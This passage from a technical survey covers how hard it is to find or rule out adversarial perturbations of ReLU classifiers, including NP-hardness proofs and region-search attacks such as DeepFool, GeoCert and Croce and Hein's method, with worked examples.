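These formulas assume inputs of 0 or 1, but an attacker can choose any value in between. If every input is $\tfrac12$, the literals in each clause sum to 1.5, so every clause appears to be true even in a formula with no solution. The network therefore has to penalise intermediate values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) does this with two ReLUs per input, $\max(\tfrac12 - x, 0) + \max(x - \tfrac12, 0)$. The sum equals $|x - \tfrac12|$, which for inputs between 0 and 1 reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ only at 0 and 1.

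One of their constructions fits everything into a single hidden layer. Written as a margin, for $n$ variables and with $s_C$ as the sum of the literals in clause $C$, it is

$$m(x) = \frac n2 - \sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| + \sum_C \max(1 - s_C,\, 0).$$

On $[0,1]^n$ this margin is never negative, and it is zero only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal. The attacker starts at the centre of the cube, where every input is $\tfrac12$ and the margin is $n/2$. The $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\tfrac12$ around the centre is the whole cube, so an attack within that distance exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The inputs of a successful attack give such a solution.

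The network for the formula "($A$ or $B$ or $C$) and (not $A$ or not $B$ or $C$)" has eight ReLUs, six for the inputs and two for the clauses.

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | What it represents | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | Starting input | 1.5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | Second clause false | 1 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | Both clauses true | 0 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | Both clauses true | 0 |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ | Midpoint of the two solutions | 1 |

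The last three rows show that the set of attacks is not convex. The margin has two parts that are each easy to minimise alone but difficult to minimise together. The clause units raise the margin, so their sum is convex, and it reaches its minimum of zero at the centre of the cube. The input units lower the margin, so without the clause units it would be concave, and every corner of the cube would be an attack.

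### From linear properties to attacks

Katz and colleagues gave a proof of this kind in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex solver. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one given set of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. Sälzer and Lange see no reason to doubt the claim, but they found two gaps in the proof and repaired both.

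One gap was in the step meant to force inputs towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues computed $\max(\delta - x, 0) + \max(x - 1 + \delta, 0)$ for a small $\delta$ and required the result to lie between 0 and $\delta$. They believed this would exclude intermediate inputs, but every input between 0 and 1 passes. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the input 0.2 gives 0, which is allowed.

The other gap was that Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can be written in a polynomial number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, and any feasible linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number.

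Deciding whether an attack exists within a given distance is a special case of checking a linear property, but it is no easier in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is NP-complete for both untargeted and targeted attacks, in the $L_\infty$ distance and in $L_p$ distances with any positive $p$.

Their proof also starts at the centre of the cube, but it rounds the inputs instead of pushing them to the corners. An input above $\tfrac12$ counts as true and any other as false. Rounding requires a step function, and a ReLU network cannot compute one on all real numbers because its output is continuous. Marro and Lombardi therefore assume fixed precision: every input fits in a fixed number of bits, and two different inputs are always at least some distance $\mu > 0$ apart. Under this assumption,

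$$\frac{\max(z, 0) - \max(z - \mu, 0)}{\mu}$$

is 0 when $z \le 0$ and 1 at every positive value that $z$ can take. Ordinary image files and floating-point numbers meet the assumption, but the set of all rational numbers in an interval does not. (The paper's printed formula for "or" outputs 1 even when both inputs are false, a slip that a shift of the threshold corrects.)

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a more recent construction, a ReLU network that accepts any real inputs rather than only those of fixed precision. Its output is zero at the centre of the cube and elsewhere at most the number of clauses that the rounded input makes true. The output reaches the total number of clauses, $q$, only if the formula has a solution. Suppose this output is the rival's logit and the correct class has a constant logit of $q - \tfrac12$. The lowest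 margin is then $-\tfrac12$ if the formula has a solution and at least $\tfrac12$ if it has none, so the result does not depend on how ties are counted.

Marro and Lombardi point out that proving no attack exists is coNP-complete. This matches the earlier difference between upper and lower bounds. An adversarial example is a short certificate that an attack exists, but every robust network has a short certificate of robustness only if NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

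Marro and Lombardi's main theorem, which concerns defence, is that deciding whether some choice of parameters makes a ReLU network robust, even at a single input, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This class contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, some condition holds?", and the standard conjecture is that its hardest problems stay hard even for a computer that solves NP problems instantly. Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

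In the hardness proof, every parameter is 0 or 1. Treating real-valued weights as unknowns makes the constraints nonlinear, because each weight multiplies an activation that is also unknown. Wurm proves that, even without ReLUs, verifying a network with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

### Approximate answers are hard too

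*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that even approximating the minimal $L_1$ perturbation is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for a network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem describes how this factor grows with $n$ and doesn't give a value for a network of a particular size.

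The proof translates the set-cover problem into a neural network. Set cover asks for the fewest sets from a collection of $d$ sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input that starts at 0 and has a positive effect only above $1 - 1/d$. For each element, the network takes the maximum effect among the sets that contain it, and the output is the minimum of these values over all elements. To make the output positive, an attacker has to choose sets that together contain every element and raise their inputs nearly to 1. The $L_1$ distance is almost the number of sets chosen, so a good approximation of the smallest distance would give a good approximation of the smallest cover.

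The result has two limitations. The $n$ in the proof is the number of elements, and building the maxima and minima out of ReLUs takes additional neurons, so the constant in front of the logarithm should be smaller than 1 if $n$ is the full neuron count. The proof also depends on the $L_1$ distance. In the $L_\infty$ distance, raising every input by the same amount is no larger a change than raising one, so the same network is trivial to attack.

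The fixed-budget form is also hard to approximate. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive maximum, which is already hard.

### Restrictions that make the problem easier

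Verification is still hard in the worst case when the network is shallow and the ball is small. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, including a tiny ball.

Having few inputs does help if the depth is also fixed. A network with $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons each has $O(n^{(\ell-1)d})$ linear regions when $d$ and $\ell$ are constants. An algorithm can then list the regions and solve a linear program in each, which takes polynomial time. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions if it takes two inputs, but it can have all $2^{100}$ activation patterns if it takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

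Froese and colleagues show that this simple method is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3SAT requires exponential time. Under this hypothesis, the exponent of $n$ has to grow in proportion to $d$ when the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth when $d$ is fixed. Analysing networks is NP-hard even with a single input if their depth has no limit. The worked network from the previous section has one input but only one hidden layer, so its three ReLUs give at most four regions.

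Sälzer and Lange observe that the problem can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear units is bounded, however many linear units there are. A stable ReLU counts as linear, so it is enough to bound the number of unstable neurons. With ten unstable neurons, there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve per rival class, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

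Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 result by Awasthi and colleagues on classifiers that compare a degree-2 polynomial with a threshold, which are not piecewise-linear networks. For these classifiers, a polynomial-time algorithm either proves the classifier robust or finds an adversarial example.

In the $L_\infty$ distance, this guarantee cannot be exact unless P = NP. The sum of $(x_i - x_j)^2$ over the edges of a graph is a polynomial that equals zero at the centre of the unit cube. Its maximum over the cube is the largest number of edges that can run between the groups when the vertices are split into two groups, which is NP-hard to compute. An efficient algorithm must therefore leave a gap between the distance it proves safe and the distance at which it finds attacks.

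### Perturbed, random and trained networks

A worst-case theorem shows that, if P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but it does not show that training produces such networks. Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely those networks are to arise. They still expect the results to matter in practice, because neural networks can learn functions as complex as Boolean formulas. This is a conjecture, since a network's ability to represent a hard formula is no evidence that training on photographs will produce one. Modern solvers handle many large 3SAT problems quickly, although 3SAT is NP-complete.

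*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report, shows that the hardness does not depend on the very regular weights used in the proofs, such as exactly 1 and $\tfrac12$. The use of such weights was one reason to think that hard networks are rare. The report adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a network whose original parameters lie between $-1$ and 1. Even then, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time.

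The proof starts from an NP-hard problem: distinguishing formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses are false under every assignment. The difference between the corresponding network outputs and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses $q$. At this noise level, the effect of the noise is smaller than that difference, so the correct answer stays the same with probability at least $1 - e^{-q/8}$. The theorem covers only networks very close to the constructed ones, and Soltanalian states that it does not imply that typical trained networks are hard.

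Theorems about networks with random weights give the opposite result. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs and independent Gaussian weights $w$ shows the basic reason. Its output $w \cdot x$ is typically about as large as $\|x\|_2$, and its gradient has length about $\sqrt d$. A change of about $\|x\|_2 / \sqrt d$ along the gradient therefore reverses the sign of the output. For an input with 784 pixels, that is about 3.6% of the length of $x$.

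Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, describe how researchers extended this to deeper networks. A 2020 paper covered fully connected ReLU networks of constant depth whose layers become narrower, and proved that gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, finds the adversarial examples. A 2021 paper relaxed the condition on width, and a 2023 paper removed it. A 2025 paper proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, but at a larger distance from the original input and without showing how to find them.

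Daniely and Mehalel prove that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights and can be found with a single gradient step. With probability at least 0.95 over the weights, this step changes the predicted class. If most input values are not close to zero, the step's length is of order $\|x\|_2 / \sqrt d$, the smallest possible order.

Their proof sketch uses gradient flow and three facts that hold with high probability. The output at the starting input is at most some constant $a$ in size. The gradient there has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays at least $2C/3$. Following it over that distance changes the output by at least

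$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$ and therefore enough to reverse the sign. The attack is easy because the network is almost linear over the short distance that the attacker has to cover.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU networks, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for them. It also requires constant depth and layers that do not widen too much. It guarantees an attack at a distance of the right order, but not the nearest attack. In the worked network, for example, following the gradient from the starting input leads to the attack at $x' = 2$, which is not the nearest. Approximate success on random networks is therefore consistent with the nearest attack being hard to find.

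Neither kind of theorem covers trained networks. Training moves the weights away from their independent random values, and some defences train the network to make its output less sensitive to the input, which can undermine the assumption that the gradient is large. Measuring how hard trained networks are to attack requires experiments.

### Convex problems can be hard, and non-convex ones easy

Hardness proofs concern whether a problem is tractable, meaning solvable in polynomial time, and some non-convex problems are. An attacker can quickly solve the non-convex problems that arise from concave margins over an $L_1$ ball or from networks with few unstable neurons. Minimising a non-convex quadratic function over a Euclidean ball also takes polynomial time.

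Convex problems can be intractable. The fixed-budget attack on one rival class can be written with a variable for the input and output of every unit. The margin is linear in these variables, and only the set of allowed values is non-convex. Replacing that set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, makes the problem convex. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of original points, and its margin is the same weighted average of their margins, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The convex problem therefore has the same minimum as the original, and computing that minimum is just as hard.

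This reformulation does not make the attack easier. Local optima over the hull are still global, but an algorithm also needs an efficient way to test whether a point is in the hull, and describing the hull may take exponentially many inequalities. If every such hull had an efficient membership test, standard convex optimisation methods would solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

In the worked network with a budget of 1.5, the lowest margin is $-0.1$, at $x' = -1.5$, and minimising over the hull gives the same value. Minimising distance requires a different hull. Over the full range from $-3$ to 3, the hull of the network's graph contains the segment from $(-3, -1.6)$ to $(3, -1)$, which has margin $-1.3$ at $x = 0$. A solver searching this hull for the nearest point with a non-positive margin would wrongly report an attack at distance zero. The exact convex version has to include the distance as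 a variable before taking the hull.

Completely positive programs are a standard form for such reformulations. They minimise a linear function of a matrix that must be a sum of products $vv^\top$, where each vector $v$ has no negative entries. Samuel Burer proved in 2009 that a large class of non-convex quadratic problems can be written exactly this way. The class includes problems with linear constraints and conditions that the product of two non-negative variables is zero, provided the feasible set is bounded. The ReLU condition $h(h - z) = 0$ has this form once $h - z$ is treated as a separate variable. The matrices that are sums of such products $vv^\top$ form a convex cone, but testing whether a given matrix belongs to it is NP-hard.

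## Solving the attack one linear region at a time

Fixing the activation pattern determines the state of every ReLU, which removes all the non-convex ReLU constraints and leaves a convex restriction of the original attack problem. The restricted problem's solution is a real adversarial example, but a closer one may lie in another linear region. Algorithms of this type differ in which regions they search, from the original input's region alone to every region that could contain a closer adversarial example.

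### From an activation pattern to a set of inequalities

Croce and Hein derive a region's formulas directly from the network's weights. Let $f^{(l)}(x)$ be the list of inputs to the ReLUs in layer $l$, and let $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ be that layer's weights and constants. Pick any point $p$, run the network on it, and record the ReLU states of each layer in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. While the states stay the same, the layer's output is $\Sigma^{(l)} f^{(l)}(x)$, and the next layer receives

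$$f^{(l+1)}(x) = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)} f^{(l)}(x) + b^{(l+1)}.$$

The first layer is already affine, with $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$. If layer $l$ has the form $V^{(l)}x + a^{(l)}$, the next layer has the same form, with

$$V^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}V^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}a^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}.$$

Repeating this up to the last layer gives the logits as $Vx + a$.

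The formula holds only where the states match those at $p$. For ReLU $i$ of layer $l$, this means $V^{(l)}_i x + a^{(l)}_i \ge 0$ if it is active at $p$ and $\le 0$ if it is inactive. These inequalities, one per hidden neuron, define the linear region $Q(p)$. Both versions allow zero, so neighbouring regions share a boundary, where their formulas agree because the network is continuous.

The three inequalities for the worked network's starting region are $x \ge -3$, $x \ge -0.5$ and $x \ge -0.9$, and the second implies the other two. Such redundancy is common. In an eight-unit example from Bastani and colleagues, six of the eight inequalities have no effect on the region.

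### The attack inside one region

Let $V_j$ and $a_j$ be the row and constant that give the logit of class $j$. The nearest attack against rival $j$ inside the region solves

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (V_y - V_j)\,x' + a_y - a_j \le 0, \quad x' \in Q(p) \cap [0,1]^n.$$

Every constraint is now linear, so the problem is a linear program for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ and a convex quadratic program for $L_2$. Solving it for each of the $K-1$ rival classes and keeping the closest result gives the best untargeted attack in the region. For an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, each quadratic program has 784 variables and 5,120 region inequalities, plus the pixel limits.

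One region also supplies a lower bound. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, point out that finding the largest ball around $x$ inside a polytope takes no solver. Its radius is the smallest distance from $x$ to any of the bounding hyperplanes, and the distance to the hyperplane $w \cdot z = c$ is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x - c|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual norm, which is $L_1$ for $L_\infty$ distances, $L_\infty$ for $L_1$ distances and $L_2$ for $L_2$ distances. If the list of hyperplanes includes those on which a margin reaches zero, no adversarial example lies strictly inside the ball.

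In the worked network, the nearest bend is at distance 0.5 and the starting region's own attack is at distance 2, so that region alone shows that the minimal perturbation is between 0.5 and 2. The true value is 1.4. For the opposite attack, from $x = 3$, the bounds meet at 1, because the margin reaches zero at that distance, before the nearest bend at distance 3.5. This proves that no attack in any region is closer.

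### Searching only the starting region

Bastani and colleagues search only the region that contains the original input. They run the network once and, for each ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, replace the "or" with the side that holds at the original input:

$$\begin{cases} z \le 0 \ \text{and}\ h = 0 & \text{if the ReLU is inactive there,} \\ z \ge 0 \ \text{and}\ h = z & \text{if it is active there.} \end{cases}$$

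(The paper's printed rule swaps the two outputs, although the "or" printed just above it is correct.)

Most of the inequalities in the resulting linear program do not affect the solution, so Bastani and colleagues save time by adding them only when needed. They first solve the program with the equalities alone, then add whichever inequalities the solution violates and solve again. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution that satisfies all of them is optimal for the full program. In the worked network, the first round returns the original input, which violates the margin condition. The second round adds that condition and returns $x' = 2$, which satisfies all the constraints. On LeNet, this approach took about 1.5 seconds per image, roughly the same as L-BFGS, whereas solving the full program at once took more than two minutes.

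Even with this severe restriction, the linear program found attacks within 20 brightness levels on more than five times as many LeNet test images as L-BFGS did, with both methods aiming at the same rival class. The average distance of these attacks was slightly larger for the linear program, at 12.4 levels against 11.9, but this doesn't make them worse, because its average includes many images on which L-BFGS found no attack within the limit. Bastani and colleagues also attacked a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack took 10 to 15 seconds per image and succeeded within 20 levels on 61.5% of images, at an average distance of 2.82 levels.

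These experiments do not measure how much closer the nearest attack outside the region might be. In the worked network, the nearest attack in the starting region is at distance 2, compared with 1.4 for the nearest attack overall. The starting region can also contain no attack. From $x = -0.6$, the starting region is the interval from $-0.9$ to $-0.5$, where the margin never falls below 0.5. The linear program is therefore infeasible, even though there is an attack at distance 0.8.

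### Linearising without the region's limits

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed for any differentiable classifier, also replaces the network with an affine function. On a ReLU network, this is the region's own formula $Vx + a$, but DeepFool applies it everywhere and ignores the inequalities that say where it holds. Without them, the nearest point at which the affine margin is zero has a closed form. For a margin $m$ with gradient $w$ at the current point $x_i$, the $L_2$ step is

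$$r_i = -\frac{m(x_i)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

When there are several rival classes, DeepFool computes the distance $m_j(x_i)/\|w_j\|_2$ to the boundary with each one and steps towards the closest boundary. If the new point is outside the linear region, the true margin there may still be positive, in which case DeepFool linearises again. It stops when the label changes, and a final 2% overshoot carries the point across the boundary.

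At $-0.6$ in the worked network, the margin is 2 and its slope is 5, so DeepFool's first step leads to $-1$. That point is in the next region, where the margin is 0.4 and the slope is 1, so the second step leads to $-1.4$. This is the nearest attack (up to the overshoot), and the restricted linear program finds none from the same start. From the original starting input, however, DeepFool goes directly to 2, as the restricted program does.

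Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the minimal perturbation. Each step is the shortest one from the current point, but the steps together may not be the shortest route from the original input. The method's main advantage is speed. On a LeNet for MNIST, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's $L_2$ length and took 0.11 seconds to compute. Those from the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 25% and took more than four seconds.

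### Random search over regions

Solving the attack in every region would give the exact answer, but there are usually far too many regions. Croce and Hein explain why it also fails in practice to solve the attack in one region, move to a neighbouring region, and follow the decision boundary towards closer attacks. The solution of the quadratic program usually lies where several region inequalities hold with equality, so several ReLUs have an input of exactly zero. If there are $k$ of them, up to $2^k - 1$ other regions meet at that point, which is more than a million when $k = 20$. Those regions also might not contain a better attack, as in the worked network, where the region next to the starting one contains no attack.

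They choose regions at random instead. Their algorithm takes a result from DeepFool, moves it back along the line to the original image until it lies on the decision boundary, and then improves it:

1. Solve the quadratic program in the original image's region, and keep the result if it is closer than DeepFool's. Let $u$ be the distance of the best attack so far.
2. Fill a pool with ten copies of this attack.
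3. Draw ten random points around each attack in the pool, at distances up to $u$, and solve the quadratic program in the region of each point. Record any new best attack. A result at most 1.5 times as far away as the best one replaces the farthest member of the pool, if it is closer than that member. Do this five times.
4. Draw ten random points around the best attack alone and treat them in the same way.
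5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the sampling radius cut to $u/2$, and again with $u/3$.

With these settings the algorithm checks at most 1,531 regions, and it skips any it has already visited. The pool keeps somewhat worse attacks so the search can leave a poor area. The algorithm draws the random distances uniformly between zero and the radius, because points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball would nearly all lie close to its surface. Large regions are more likely to contain a random point, so the search favours them.

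This search fails on the worked network. DeepFool and the starting region both give the attack at 2, and every sampled point is within 2 of it, so no sample falls to the left of zero. All the samples lie in the starting region, so the search returns 2 however long it runs.

Croce and Hein compared their search with Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack on 18 fully connected networks. The networks had one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units and were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a set of German traffic signs. Half were trained adversarially, with attacked images added to the training data. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were larger on average on 16 of the 18 networks, by 1.3% to 9.0%. On the other two, the ten-layer MNIST networks, they were smaller by 1.1% and 0.3%. Croce and Hein count only the first as a defeat, because on the second network Carlini and Wagner's attack found no adversarial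 example for 12.2% of the images, which the average excludes.

The two attacks differed more on some images than on average. Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was five times as long as the one from the region search on one image, and 27% as long on another. Both attacks give upper bounds on the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so in each case the attack with the longer perturbation was far from the minimum.

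Croce and Hein also took 79 images on which the region search had done at least 5% worse than Carlini and Wagner's attack, and restarted the search from its own result six times in a row. The average ratio of Carlini and Wagner's distance to the region search's rose from 0.865 to 0.930, and the region search ended ahead on 24 of the 79 images. The first run had therefore often missed closer attacks that later runs found, and even after all seven runs a closer attack was known for most of the images. On two networks small enough for an exact solver, however, the region search found the nearest attack for all 50 test images.

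### Scaling the search to millions of units

The original program ran on CPUs and computed the matrix of region inequalities explicitly. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 2.88 million units. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the matrix for one region would contain nearly nine billion numbers.

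The solver uses only products of this matrix with vectors, so it never has to build the matrix. The network can compute these products because $V^{(l)}$ is the derivative of layer $l$ with respect to the input. One kind of product takes a forward pass, and the other takes a forward and a backward pass. The whole computation therefore fits on a graphics processor (GPU) if the network does.

The solver solves the dual of the quadratic program, a maximisation problem in which every feasible value is a lower bound on the smallest distance in the region. It can abandon the region as soon as this bound exceeds the distance of the best attack so far. It also stops after 500 iterations with an approximate solution. If the resulting image is not misclassified, the program moves it slightly farther from the original and tests it again. The new version was about a thousand times faster than the old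 one.

Croce and colleagues also changed the starting points. For each of several high-scoring rival classes, they take the closest training image that the network correctly assigns to that class. They then bisect the line between that image and the original to find a point near the decision boundary. The search checks 400 or 500 regions from each point. Using several starting points reduces the risk of searching on only one side of the original. In the worked network, for example, a training example of the rival class at $-3$ would lead the bisection to the nearest attack, at $-1.4$.

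The biggest gain was on an MNIST network adversarially trained with $L_\infty$ perturbations. The table gives the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of 500 test images it still classifies correctly after an $L_2$ attack of limited size. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| $L_2$ limit | Projected gradient descent, 10,000 restarts | Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Region search |
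|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

At a limit of 2.0, someone using only the other attacks could conclude that the network resists attack on more than half of the images, when it resists on at most 3.2%. Such large differences were unusual. On the traffic-sign networks, the region search matched or beat every other attack at every limit, but its largest lead was 4.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average, and on the network with 2.88 million units, the region search and projected gradient descent gave similar results. The strongest argument for the region search is that, in the main experiments on the three datasets, it was never more than 5 percentage points behind the best attack for any network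 and limit, while projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack were each at least 50 points behind in at least one case.

It is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 18 minutes per image. By comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 55 hours, projected gradient descent took 18 hours for each limit, and DeepFool took under a minute.

### Visiting regions in order of distance

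GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, can prove that it has found the nearest attack, which a random search cannot. It explores regions outwards from the original input, crossing from one to the next through facets, the flat faces with one dimension fewer than the region itself. Unless the weights happen to line up exactly, crossing a facet between two regions changes the state of exactly one ReLU. Moving only through facets spares GeoCert from treating the very large number of regions that can meet at a corner as neighbours, since it can reach a region on the far side by crossing several facets in turn.

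GeoCert cuts off the part of each region that the network misclassifies, so some facets lie on the decision boundary. It computes the distance from the original input to each facet of the starting region, using a linear or quadratic program, and puts the facets in a queue. At each step it removes the closest facet. If that facet is on the decision boundary, GeoCert stops and returns its distance. Otherwise, it moves to the region on the other side and adds the new facets to the queue.

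In the worked network, each facet is a single point:

| Facets in the queue, with distances | Facet removed | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ (0.5) and 2 (2) | $-0.5$ | Region from $-0.9$ to $-0.5$ |
| $-0.9$ (0.9) and 2 (2) | $-0.9$ | Region from $-3$ to $-0.9$ |
| $-1.4$ (1.4) and 2 (2) | $-1.4$ | Attacks |

GeoCert returns 1.4, the exact size of the minimal perturbation. The attack at distance 2 was in the queue from the start, but it was never the closest facet in the queue.

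GeoCert's answer is exact because no attack can be closer to the original input than $d$, the distance to the closest facet in the queue. The straight line from the input to any attack starts in a region that GeoCert has opened and must leave the opened regions through a facet in the queue. That facet is at distance $d$ or more, so the attack is too. When the closest facet is on the decision boundary, the nearest attack is exactly at distance $d$. Before that, $d$ is a lower bound, so GeoCert gives a useful answer even if it runs out of time.

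GeoCert has to open every region closer than the nearest attack, and there can be exponentially many of them. Jordan and colleagues reduce the work in two ways. Any known attack gives an upper bound, so the algorithm can discard facets beyond it. They also order the facets by

$$\|z - x\| + \min_{j \neq y} \frac{m_j(z)}{L_j}$$

instead of distance alone, where $z$ is a point on the facet and $L_j$ is an upper limit on how fast the margin $m_j$ can change. The second term is the least distance still to go from $z$ before a margin can reach zero. In the worked network the steepest slope is 5, so the facet at $-0.5$ gets the value $0.5 + 2.5/5 = 1$. The lower bound after removing the first facet is then 1 instead of 0.5.

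Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert to completion on two networks, with 40 and 70 hidden units, that distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7. A mixed-integer solver, which represents each ReLU's state by a variable that is 0 or 1, found the same distances in less time. In the $L_2$ norm, the solver took an average of 5.8 seconds on the 40-unit network, while GeoCert took 21.9. On the 70-unit network, the solver took 4.0 seconds and GeoCert took 4.8.

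Neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes on a network with 60 hidden units. By then, GeoCert had proved larger lower bounds, such as 2.25 against 2.0 on one image and 1.36 against 1.0 on another. This comparison favours GeoCert because the solver tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report a bound in between.

### Using whole hyperplanes instead of facets

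Computing the exact distance to a facet requires solving an optimisation problem. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the closed formula given above to measure the distance to the entire hyperplane that contains the facet. The hyperplane is never farther away than the facet, so for a given budget $\varepsilon$ the algorithm visits every region it needs to, and sometimes a few more. If it exhausts its queue without finding a decision boundary within $\varepsilon$, this proves that the input has no attack within that distance.

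The shortcut can be inconclusive when the hyperplane of a decision boundary lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original input. The algorithm runs the network on the point of the hyperplane closest to that input. If the network misclassifies it, the point is an attack. If not, the point lies outside the region whose formula the algorithm was using, and the real boundary inside the region may or may not be within $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm returns "unknown".

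With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the algorithm proves the worked network robust after examining two regions. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the middle region's formula, $5x + 5$, puts a decision boundary at $-1$, but the true margin there is 0.4, so the basic version returns "unknown". A second version continues through the rest of the queue to look for a real attack, and here it finds the one at $-1.4$ in the left-hand region. In tests on four MNIST networks, this version reduced the number of "unknown" results from 40 to 15 out of 400.

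Fromherz and colleagues compared it with GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver on 100 images per network, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image. The table shows how many images each method decided, either by proving robustness or by finding an attack.

| MNIST network | Hidden units | Fast Geometric Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 95 | 91 | 67 |
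| 6 layers of 20 | 120 | 88 | 58 | 0 |
| 3 layers of 40 | 120 | 60 | 27 | 0 |
| 9 layers of 20 | 180 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

On the smallest network, the median time was 0.012 seconds for Fast Geometric Projections, 11 seconds for GeoCert and 97 seconds for the mixed-integer solver. Jordan and colleagues found the mixed-integer solver faster than GeoCert, but on a different task. In their $L_2$ tests, the nearest attacks were about 1.6 away on average, so GeoCert had to search a much larger ball than one of radius 0.25.

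The difficulty for these methods depends on how many regions lie within the budget. The number of hidden units alone does not determine it, since the two networks with 120 units gave very different results. Fromherz and colleagues also tested a network with 2,000 hidden units whose training had pushed the region boundaries away from the training images. Their algorithm decided 93 of 100 images, with a median time of 0.057 seconds, and returned "unknown" for the other seven.

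## Convex relaxations and the gap they leave

A search over linear regions proves a lower bound on the minimal perturbation by checking every region in a ball, and there may be exponentially many. A convex relaxation instead gets a lower bound by solving one convex problem per rival class. It enlarges the set of values that the network's variables can take into a convex set, then minimises the margin over that set. The convex set contains every value the network can compute, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive for every rival class, no attack exists within the budget. If it is zero or below for any class, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may lie at values the network never computes.

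### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. On this range the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the other from $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as its corners, and its sides give three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

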